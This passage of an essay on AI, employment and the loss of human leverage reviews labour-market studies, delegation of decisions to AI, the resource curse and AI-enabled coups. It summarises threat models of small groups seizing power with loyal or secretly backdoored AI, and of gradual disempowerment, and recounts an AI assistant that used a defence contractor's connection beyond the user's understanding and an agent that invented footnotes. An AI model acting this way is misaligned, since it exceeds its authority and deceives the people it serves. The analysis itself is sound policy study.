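The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand over whole tasks or work through them with the model. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but not in the same way where they mostly collaborate. In the latter occupations, workers over 40 have done slightly better than average. This pattern is the best reason to think AI is partly responsible for the fall, because an ordinary slump in office work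 wouldn't obviously produce it.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and their results have some serious weaknesses. Graduates tend to do the most exposed jobs, so anything that hurt graduates after the pandemic could look like an effect of AI. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers halves, from 18 percentage points to 9. (They reply that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI could hurt graduates precisely by doing what they learned at university.)

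Government data cast more doubt on the decline in the ADP sample. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell 13 points behind that in the least exposed jobs in that sample, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The decline is probably real among those firms, but it may be much smaller in the country as a whole.

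### Was it remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame working from home instead. A new recruit takes up some of a senior colleague's time at first and benefits the firm later, once skilled. If everyone works from home, supervision takes longer and the recruit learns more slowly, so the firm would rather hire somebody experienced. This effect is hard to separate from AI's, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI threatens. Lambert and Schindler find a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures across occupations.

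Researchers tested whether AI or remote work explains the fall in the junior share of new hires, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in that share. When both are in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero. Firms and regions that actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire fewer juniors.

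The timing supports their case. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that the junior share of hires in all four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused that fall. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports a similar result for pay. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

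Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from payroll data. Adjusting for remote work reduces their gap only from 18 points to 15. Young people's employment has also grown more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk. Some economists, including Iscenko and Millet (2026), who call the AI diagnosis flawed, have suggested that the rise in interest rates in 2022 may be to blame. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend not to be exposed to AI, and that adjusting for interest rates barely changes the result.

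The dates suggest that each side may be right about a different period. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with all controls included, and other causes probably explain the earlier falls. The gap then kept widening until at least mid-2026, long after the shift to remote work. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, do not rule out a strong effect of AI. Remote work may also have made AI easier to adopt, because a manager who already sends instructions and receives finished work online can send the same instructions to software.

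Studies of unemployment have found much less. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use the government's monthly household survey to study Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They concentrate on June, July and August 2026, because new graduates look for work in the summer and their unemployment rate is then almost 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included people who want a job but have not been looking for one. They did find some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

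This is compatible with the payroll figures. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a warehouse is not counted among young programmers, but she is not unemployed. If many people are in her position, AI is moving workers between jobs without yet making them obsolete. The household survey is also small, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a modest rise in unemployment.

Canadian figures are harder to reconcile with the American ones. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* describes a Statistics Canada analysis of labour force surveys up to August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could most easily replace people. If AI were driving the decline, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. Hiring in jobs that involve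 a lot of coding did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but one of the study's researchers thinks this happened because firms had hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

If AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should shrink. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a mostly stable mix of occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab at Yale, which published that work, still saw no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Totals like these would show mass replacement, but they could easily miss a problem among people in their early twenties, who made up only 7.4% of the ADP sample.

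### What employers have done

Interviews with employers help explain how AI could reduce the need for workers without causing many layoffs. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), whose title means roughly "they don't fire you, they just don't hire you", describes 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists held at 58 American firms. Only two of the firms had abolished a job entirely because of automation and put somebody out of work. Two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it. All 58 firms were Anthropic customers, so they are probably keener on AI than most employers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in what they say.

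Outside contractors have done worst. Nine firms had cut back on contractors, including developers, lawyers and customer service staff, and one financial company had dropped well over a hundred data processors and developers in other countries. A firm has to describe a task precisely before sending it abroad, and a precisely described task is easier to give to AI. American payroll data would miss these losses because these workers were not on an American payroll.

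Six AI start-ups estimated that they would need an average of four times as many employees without AI. But without AI, a start-up with 10 employees might have charged more, sold less and never hired another 30, or it might not exist, so the estimate does not show that it has replaced 30 people. If such start-ups take customers from older competitors, though, those competitors' employees could lose their jobs because of AI even if their own employers never bought it.

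Counts of layoffs are small by comparison. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* gives the bank's total for American companies from May 2023 to October 2026. That is less than 3% of the 7.4 million displaced workers the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted between 2023 and 2025 alone, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). Employers may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, which would make the bank's figure too high, but the figure also leaves out people firms decided not to hire. People Matters also cites an OECD survey in which employers who used AI were more than three times as likely to report adding staff as cutting them.

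### Can AI do the work?

AI has improved much faster on tests of paid work than employment figures might suggest. For the best-known test, GDPval, hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations. In 2025, the best systems matched or beat professionals on nearly half of the tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts by February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them by then.

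The Epoch article's author then tried to automate three parts of his own job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each:

- Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from data he supplied. After about forty comments over two rounds, there were still so many small errors that he would rather have started again.
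- Two AI agents had to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, a chore that takes him about two hours when he also posts it on Epoch's own site. One could not manage the copying and pasting. The other moved the main text and made up the footnotes.

He gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026, and guessed that it would have a 50% chance on all of them by early 2029. Newer systems would probably do better than the ones he tried, and a more patient user might also get better results.

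High test scores make AI seem closer to replacing people than it is, partly because tests have to use tasks with clear instructions and a product that somebody can grade. Jobs also include work that nobody would think to put in a test or a job description, so an AI that could do everything listed might still not be able to do the job. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcasts by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, they would spend that time following up on the guest's answers, which they expect to be harder to automate.

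How much time AI saves also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, AI gets it right nine times out of ten, and a person can check the result in 20 minutes. If she redoes the failures herself, each task takes her 32 minutes on average, and she can do nearly four people's work. If the only way to find a mistake is to redo the work, checking takes the full two hours and the same AI saves her no time. This may be why AI has spread so quickly in programming, where running the code is often a quick way to test it. Even when one person can do the work of four, the other three keep their jobs if lower prices lead customers to order four times as much.

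But scores can also understate what AI will do to jobs. A test measures whether AI can do a task the way people do it now, while a firm can reorganise its work so that it no longer needs the task. Qubit reports that the firms that did best had redesigned jobs around AI instead of just handing out the software. Some of the effect may also be hidden for now because workers keep the time they save. One manager complained that his staff used the ten hours a week AI saved them to walk their dogs. Experts may also slow adoption, since they often have to help build the systems that would replace them, which one person compared to digging your own grave. These delays protect jobs only until a competitor finds a way round them.

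### Services that people want from a person

Some customers want a human to do a job even if a machine could do it equally well. Chess programs can beat any grandmaster, but people still pay to watch grandmasters play each other, although few players make a living this way. Customers might also prefer human waiters, nannies, priests, therapists and musicians.

Customers may choose a person because they like dealing with a human or because they think a human does the job better, so it is hard to tell how much of this demand would last. A patient who sees a human therapist only because chatbots give poor advice would switch once the advice improved. Employment of home health aides has risen since ChatGPT's release, most of all among the youngest workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. This growth does not show that clients prefer humans, because no machine can yet help a frail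 person out of the bath.

Some evidence also suggests that working with people offers little protection by itself. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a dissertation from the research institute RAND, compares occupations between 2005 and 2023. Overall, the occupations more exposed to AI grew faster. But among those that mainly involve assisting or influencing people, the more exposed ones had slower growth in both jobs and wages. These are only correlations, and most of the period was before ChatGPT.

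These services could employ many people if society became rich enough. Suppose machines did all other work, so all wages came from customers who wanted a human. If wages are 60% of national income today and income grew tenfold, customers could keep total wages at today's level by spending only 6% of the new income on human services, which does not seem far-fetched.

How widely wealth is spread matters more. If one household in a hundred owned nearly everything, each rich household would have to buy the full working time of 99 others to keep them all employed. It might want a cook, a tutor and some musicians, but it would run out of work to offer long before it had employed all 99 households. If ownership were widely spread, people could sell services to one another, and this kind of work could support far more of them.

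Customers' demand for human workers would end if they stopped caring whether a person did the work, or if they could no longer tell the difference. It would also weaken as the price gap grew. Some clients might pay £60 for an hour with a human therapist when the software costs £50, but fewer would when it costs £1. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, note that robots already help look after people in some elder-care homes. People who grow up with such machines may not share their parents' preference for a human.

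### Jobs that the law reserves for people

The law can reserve jobs for people whatever machines can do. Most countries let only a human judge sentence a defendant, and only licensed clinicians prescribe strong drugs. These rules protect jobs more dependably than customers' preference for human workers does, because an employer cannot get around them by offering a lower price.

Laws that reserve work for people usually protect only a decision, and a job involves many hours of other work. A doctor who spends six minutes on each prescription can issue 80 in an eight-hour day. If AI examined the records and drafted the prescription, and she took 15 seconds to read and sign it, she could issue 1,920. One doctor would then do the work of 24 without any change in the law. Rules about staff numbers preserve more jobs. An airliner must carry two pilots and a nursery must keep a set ratio of adults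 to children, however good the technology is.

A legislature could repeal such rules, and it would come under pressure to do so if patients were waiting months for something that machines did cheaply abroad. A shortage of qualified people might also undermine the rules. The RAND dissertation includes interviews about medical coding, the job of turning patients' records into standard billing codes. AI now does the simple cases on which new coders used to learn, while the difficult cases need more expertise than before. If the same thing happened in law or medicine, a country could run short of the professionals its laws required, and letting machines take over would start to look like the practical answer.

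New regulation of AI may not keep work for people either. Perlo and colleagues want mandatory testing and certification for advanced robots, and clearer rules about who is liable for accidents. These proposals are sensible for public safety, but they could also speed up the replacement of workers. A hospital, for example, would be more willing to replace staff with a robot that had passed an official test.

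### Physical work

Manual work looks safer than office work for now, because robots have lagged behind software. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of text that people had already written, but nobody had collected comparable data on how to grip a wet plate or climb a ladder with a bucket. Robots can practise in computer simulations, but what they learn there often fails in a real kitchen or on a building site.

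By September 2025, when Perlo and colleagues reviewed the field, robots had completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries in largely unfamiliar places. Companies had also released AI models that turn what a robot sees and hears into movements, but hardware good enough to use them was arriving slowly. A robot that succeeds in a demonstration like these is still a long way from one that can clean a different house every day for years without breaking anything. There is little sign in the ADP figures for autumn 2026 that robots have started to affect young manual workers as AI may have affected young programmers. Employment trends among stock clerks differ little by age, and young home health aides are gaining jobs.

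Manual work may not have room for everyone who lost an office job. In the ADP sample, the most exposed fifth of occupations employed 38.3% of workers in November 2022, and the least exposed fifth employed only 6.4%. If one in five people from the most exposed jobs moved to the least exposed ones, the workforce there would more than double. (The true imbalance is smaller, because the sample overrepresents exposed occupations.) Unless demand for cleaners, carers and builders grew as quickly, their pay would fall. Office automation could therefore lower manual workers' wages years before robots could do their jobs.

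Better robots would end this protection once they cost less than a person. Suppose a robot cost $50,000, lasted five years and worked 6,000 hours a year. It would cost about $1.70 an hour before power and repairs, which is less than a person in a rich country could live on. But firms would have to build each robot, while they can copy software almost for free. Even after a robot could do most manual work, it might take many years to make enough of them to replace hundreds of millions of people.

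### Work that someone has to answer for

People might also keep work in which somebody has to take the blame. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a highly autonomous robot surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. It is unclear who should compensate the patient, and the robot cannot be struck off or sent to prison. Smaller risks can also make people reluctant to hand work over to AI. When Epoch's author was testing an agent, it moved the cursor over the button that would have sent an article with invented footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. He was ready to step in, but supervising an agent this closely is still work.

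Employers do seem to be moving people towards this kind of role. Some firms in the Anthropic interviews had moved staff whose work AI had taken over into jobs such as dealing with clients. But accountability may not need many people. EconoTimes reports that Jason Furman, a former chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that a team of about 10 with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work. The number depends on how carefully people check what AI has done. A firm designing a bridge will need many engineers if they have to verify every calculation, but only one if she just has to sign the last page, mainly so that someone is legally liable.

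This work would shrink as AI built up a good record. If robot surgeons made half as many mistakes as human ones, insurers would charge hospitals more for operations by humans. Manufacturers could also promise to compensate anyone their machines injured, which would satisfy many customers. People would insist on a human longest where they want someone who can be punished or who can face them in person, as they might after a death in hospital or a wrongful conviction.

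### How obsolescence would show up in the statistics

When automation only moves people between jobs, displaced workers eventually find other work that pays about as well. If human labour were becoming obsolete, the work available to them would get worse too. Because people can be employed for very little pay, wages, vacancies and labour's share of income would show the difference better than the unemployment rate.

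| Measure | Ordinary reshuffling | Approaching obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of displaced workers in their new jobs | Drops, then recovers | Drops further for each new group |
| Pay in jobs that AI cannot do | Rises as richer customers buy more | Falls as displaced workers crowd in |
| Vacancies | Fall in some occupations and rise in others | Fall almost everywhere while output grows |
| Labour share | May fall while average pay rises | Falls so fast that average pay falls too |

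Vacancies also fall everywhere in a recession, but output falls too. A shrinking labour share is a warning only if pay is also falling. Average pay will probably fall too late to give much warning, because in Korinek and Suh's example wages climb steeply until shortly before they collapse.

So far, pay has changed less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see little difference in base salaries between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who have stayed with the same employer, pay has grown a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, so starting pay should change sooner, but the starting pay of young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure. The data exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the income in some of the most exposed jobs, so part of the adjustment could be missing from these figures.

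The findings on people who have lost their jobs are more worrying. Infobae describes a Goldman Sachs study of more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The official survey does not record whether AI was the reason, so the bank scored each person on how exposed their occupation was to AI, how widely their industry used it and whether their employer had abolished the post. Since 2025, the people it classed as probably displaced by AI have taken about a month longer to find work than the others, and have been about 10 percentage points more likely to still be out of work after a year. Before 2023 there was no significant difference between the groups. The bank considers the effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology, which is consistent with an ordinary, if painful, reshuffling of jobs.

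Goldman found that many of the people displaced by AI, especially older ones, moved to jobs that were equally or more exposed to it. This partly resembles Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages drop once some workers have to go back to tasks that machines can also do. They may have taken those jobs because their experience suited them, and exposure only means that AI might be able to do the work. But if this continued, and each move brought lower pay, it would be much stronger evidence of obsolescence than any number of layoffs in one profession.

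Among Americans who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found full-time work again, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous official survey. These figures cover every cause of job loss, and a slow labour market could explain the drop. Since 2022, employers have been hiring less both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that are not. A further fall would point clearly to AI only if it came in a year when output was growing and hiring had recovered, and the survey comes out only once every two years.

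## What power would people lose along with their jobs?

People could lose control of important decisions in firms, governments and armies, because organisations that let AI decide would beat those that waited for a person. They could also lose leverage, the power they have because rulers and owners need their work, taxes or military service. Some historical evidence supports the worry about leverage, but all of it comes from states that still needed many of their people.

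### From advice to a rubber stamp

At the older insurer, adjusters still decide claims, and at first AI only makes recommendations. After a year, the firm can look up what happened whenever an adjuster disagreed. Suppose that in every 1,000 claims the adjusters overrule the software 60 times, and are right 20 times and wrong 40 times. The firm would make fewer mistakes without their reviews, and it would also pay its customers sooner. A sensible manager would then keep human review only for unusual claims. But nobody has time to read every claim to find the unusual ones, so the software would choose which claims the adjusters see.

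The same reasoning applies further up the firm. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how AI could change the incentives of states and companies, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine a large company in 2030 with access to an AI system that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee, for $10,000 a year. In their scenario, the company first hires fewer juniors, and lays people off only when a recession or a bad quarter comes. Later systems work better when managers don't interrupt them, so the company cuts the managers too. Eventually only the top executives remain, and the board notices that the AI systems have more information about the company than the chief executive does. At a few companies, the board replaces the executives as well.

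Drago and Laine call this last step their most speculative. They think that taste, local knowledge and long-range planning might keep human chief executives useful for years, and that regulators, unions or sceptical investors could slow the earlier steps. Firms would also have reason to keep human review where a rare mistake could ruin them. If one of the adjusters' 20 good catches each year saved the insurer from bankruptcy, the review would be worth keeping despite the 40 bad ones. Delegation is therefore likely to go fastest where decisions are frequent, mistakes do little harm and results come in quickly.

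The law would keep some people on company boards. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires directors to be human (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). The insurer's directors would still meet and vote. But if AI had prepared the accounts, the options and the forecasts, and the company had lost money whenever the board rejected its advice, the vote would be a formality. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story about someone who authorises a much smaller decision without knowing what it involves. An AI assistant offers to speed up the user's home internet, and the user taps "Yes" and declines to read the technical details. Three months later, two FBI agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection.

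A director is really in charge only if she can learn what is happening from a source other than the AI, has time to judge it, and can refuse without wrecking the company. Competition makes it harder to refuse. If she insisted on studying every decision for a month, she would keep her authority, but the company would lose customers to faster competitors.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes further pressures. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. People and firms also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. The insurer would stop training adjusters well before it could do without them, and ten years later it might have nobody left who could tell whether the software was deciding claims properly.

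### A commander with no time to refuse

Armies would face the same pressure, but more strongly, because they can lose a battle by deciding too slowly. Suppose an air-defence command detects missiles 60 kilometres away, travelling at a kilometre a second. If an officer needs 20 seconds to check each target, she can approve three shots in the minute before the missiles arrive. Checking 50 missiles would take her almost 17 minutes.

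The commander's obvious answer is to let software fire at anything that meets certain criteria unless somebody intervenes. Navies have long accepted this for the guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. If the enemy then uses AI to change its tactics every few hours, staff officers can't rewrite the criteria fast enough, so the software starts to rewrite them too. The commander can still switch the system off, but doing so during an attack would leave a city undefended, and between attacks she has to rely on the system's own reports to decide whether to switch it off.

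Speed is less valuable where a false alarm would be worse than a delay. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of American missiles and correctly reported it as a false alarm. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, a short book on how automation could undermine democracy, says there may be no AI version of Petrov if AI does exactly what its users ask. (Fisher credits Petrov with refusing to launch nuclear weapons, but his job was to pass on warnings.) Nuclear powers all benefit if their rivals decide slowly, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Countries have no such shared interest in slow air defence. People might therefore keep the decision to start a nuclear war long after they had given up most decisions in an ordinary one, although a president might still have to act on a warning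 from AI.

### What rulers need from the people they rule

People can have leverage over a ruler even when they have no part in the decisions. A king who makes every decision himself still needs farmers to feed him, merchants to tax and soldiers to fight, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the historian Charles Tilly in tracing much of modern government to this dependence. States that needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

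Workers and taxpayers can use their leverage by striking, emigrating or hiding their income. People who work for the state can also refuse orders. Fisher lists dozens of informal checks that exist only because institutions rely on human workers. For example, a clerk can leak a document, and a police officer can overlook a harmless offence. Talented people can decline to work for a cause they despise, which is one reason tyrants often end up with loyal but incompetent helpers. Most of these checks were not created by law, so they could disappear without any legal change if AI replaced the workers.

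Cruelty also weakens rulers. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's population, which crippled the country's ability to fight, and a Vietnamese invasion then destroyed the regime. A ruler with an automated economy and army could treat people as badly without weakening either.

Fisher overstates how reliable the old checks were, claiming for example that soldiers will rarely fire on civilians. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, other units went in, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. Refusal stops a ruler only if enough people refuse together. But the ruler can't be sure in advance how many will, and that uncertainty has probably prevented some massacres.

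### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine use the idea of leverage to predict how states would treat people whose work they no longer needed. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people either bring in money or could remove the organisations from power. A government that pays for a child's schooling recovers some of the money when the child grows up and pays tax. If AI companies supplied nearly all the government's revenue, it would recover very little.

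Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer people than one would expect. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from such resources instead of from taxing its citizens. In 2022, taxes on companies averaged 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for signs that rich countries' governments are starting to rely on AI companies for revenue the way these two rely on oil.

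AI could make rulers much less dependent on people than oil has. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, administer the country and guard the ruler. Its oil will also run out one day, which gives a far-sighted ruler a reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them. A state whose AI systems and robots could do all those jobs and keep improving would not need those workers or have that reason to educate people.

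Drago and Laine also argue that competition would discourage generosity, because a state that taxed AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind one that let the companies reinvest the money. The strength of this argument depends on how much AI increases output. If output grew tenfold, a government could pay people as much as the whole country earns today with a tax of a tenth of the new output. A rival that paid its citizens nothing would have about 11% more to invest, which might matter in an arms race but would not make generosity impossible. If output only doubled, the same payments would take half of it, and the argument would be much stronger.

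### What oil did to democracy

Researchers have argued for decades about whether oil has these political effects. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed their work in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. He also found that it increases some kinds of corruption.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) had disputed this. Countries that depend on oil differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences might explain both their politics and their dependence. A badly governed country, for instance, might depend on oil because nobody wants to build factories there. To remove the permanent differences between countries, Haber and Menaldo in effect compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no resource curse. When they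 looked separately at 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they concluded that resources had helped or made no difference in 45 and might have harmed the other eight.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Most of the two centuries can't be used to test oil's effect, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. By 2006, 49 did. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships below the $100 threshold became democracies more than twice as often as those above it, and with a $500 threshold, five times as often.

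They also found a mistake in the study of the 53 countries. Most of those countries had become more democratic over time, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a curse. But the study did not compare them with countries without much oil, which had moved towards democracy much faster.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the oil nationalisations of the 1970s. Until then, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Once governments took control, rulers could use the money to lower taxes and reward supporters.

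Oil seems to have strengthened rulers only when the money reached them. A government that owned or taxed the leading AI companies would resemble Saudi Arabia's after it nationalised its oil industry. Most countries have no such companies, so if foreign AI replaced their workers, their governments would lose the tax on wages and get little in return. They would have less reason to invest in their citizens, but also less money to control them.

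Ross has long argued that the curse exists, so he was hardly neutral, but he and Andersen got this result using their opponents' data and methods. It also holds if they place the break in any year from 1982 to 1990. Some doubt remains because six of the eleven countries in their longest comparison of oil producers lie around the Persian Gulf, where wars and foreign protection have also shaped politics since 1980. Oil money probably helps dictators survive, though perhaps less than the raw figures indicate.

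That finding is about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, but for people who already live in a democracy, the more relevant risk is losing it. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known case, put its oil money into a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that other countries could easily copy this, because when Norway found oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, sound courts and an active press.

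This is good news for established democracies, and Drago and Laine may be too quick to set it aside. But if oil supplies 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, much of the other 70% comes from people's work and spending. Norway also still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and oil engineers. We can learn from its history that a democracy can manage a huge windfall well, but not what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed anyone's work.

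Oil-rich dictatorships have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had one autocrat for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers building welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as the Sultan of Oman did. So people whose work a ruler doesn't need can still get a share of the wealth if they can credibly threaten revolt.

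### Armies, revolts and the vote

Fear of revolt may also help explain why people have the vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed in 2000 that European elites extended the franchise in the nineteenth century to prevent revolutions. The elites could have promised the poor higher spending instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the promise would last once the threat of revolt had passed. Giving them the vote made the promise credible because it gave them a say in later decisions. Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which widened the electorate, followed riots in several cities.

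On this theory, a right can outlast the threat that produced it. But people who have not yet won any rights would struggle to win them if AI made revolt hopeless, as Drago and Laine expect cheap autonomous drones and AI surveillance to do. A ruler in Oman's position could then stop paying for the welfare state, or never create one.

Other researchers have linked political concessions to mass armies. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that top tax rates rose much more in countries that mobilised large armies in the First World War than in countries that did not. They argue that governments that had conscripted the poor came under pressure to tax the rich more heavily. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to many women over 30, in the last year of the war. Drago and Laine cite a broader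 history, *The Great Leveler*, according to which every large fall in inequality followed a total war, a revolution, the collapse of a state or a pandemic.

There are many exceptions. Prussia conscripted its young men for a century and kept a voting system that favoured the rich until it lost the First World War in 1918. The Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history and no free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without conscripting them. Schools are also weaker evidence of bargaining power than they seem. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political scientist Agustina Paglayan as evidence that public education grew because states depended on their citizens, but she argues that governments often built schools after civil conflict to teach children obedience.

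The end of conscription is a partial test of what happens when a state needs its people less. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States in 1973 and Germany in 2011. None took the vote away from anyone as a result, and none seems to have considered it. This suggests that a state that needs its people less doesn't quickly take away their political rights, at least where elections are well established. The test is only partial because all three states still needed their citizens' taxes and work, and still relied on human soldiers, who would have had to enforce any attack on the vote.

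### Coups with fewer accomplices

A coup needs accomplices, and any of them might refuse or talk. If each person in a plot has a 99% chance of going along with it and keeping quiet, a plot of five people stays intact 95% of the time, a plot of 100 people 37% of the time, and a plot of 500 less than 1% of the time. If AI systems could do the work of 495 of the 500, the plot would need only five people, and its chance of staying intact would rise to 95%. The true odds would not follow this calculation exactly, because real conspirators influence one another and many join whichever side looks likely to win.

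*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly build a loyalty into systems that an army later bought and trusted. A few people could also have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

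Fisher focuses on elected leaders who already control a government. Intelligence agencies can collect far more messages than their staff could read, but AI could read them all and look for signs of disloyalty. An automated police force could invent evidence against millions of opponents, and an automated justice department could prosecute them, with no official in a position to object. A committee meant to oversee the leader might never find out, because it depends on people lower down to tell it what is going on.

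Automation could also make dictatorship more attractive. Fisher points out that rich Americans live at least as comfortably as Kim Jong Un and don't have to worry about assassins. Today, most would-be dictators would end up ruling a poorer country, because the most capable people would flee or stop trying. If machines produced the wealth, a dictator could drive away everyone with talent and lose very little.

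All of this requires AI that obeys the plotters, so better alignment would make a coup easier. The risk also depends on which institutions automate first. As long as soldiers are human, a leader with very capable AI has to persuade or deceive them, which is much harder than giving an order to a machine, even if AI helps. An automated army could even be safer than a human one if its makers built it to refuse unlawful orders, as General Xu did in 1989, and nobody could secretly change it. But states might not buy machines that could disobey them.

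### How one loss could lead to another

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could replace people a little at a time in the economy, culture and government, until these systems no longer served human interests. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no economy or government has ever run without people.

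American households do about 70% of the spending in the US economy, so companies mostly make things that people want. Suppose household spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, mostly through AI companies trading with one another. Households would then account for 1.4% of spending. People would be twice as well off, but a company choosing between building a hospital and a data centre would have little reason to consider what they want.

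The paper treats culture as ideas and habits that compete to spread. Until now they have needed people to adopt them and pass them on. A belief that ruined or killed most of its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage to some extent. AI could write, recommend and repeat ideas whether or not they were good for anybody.

The best example in the paper is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and companies trained later models on material that included these posts. Some of those models would then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting, though nobody came to much harm. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because the return of a chatbot's personality is weak evidence that an ideology could survive without believers.

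In government, AI could replace taxpayers, security forces and officials, as already described. It could also help write and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for people to follow without it. Citizens would still vote, but the politicians they elected might not understand the laws they passed.

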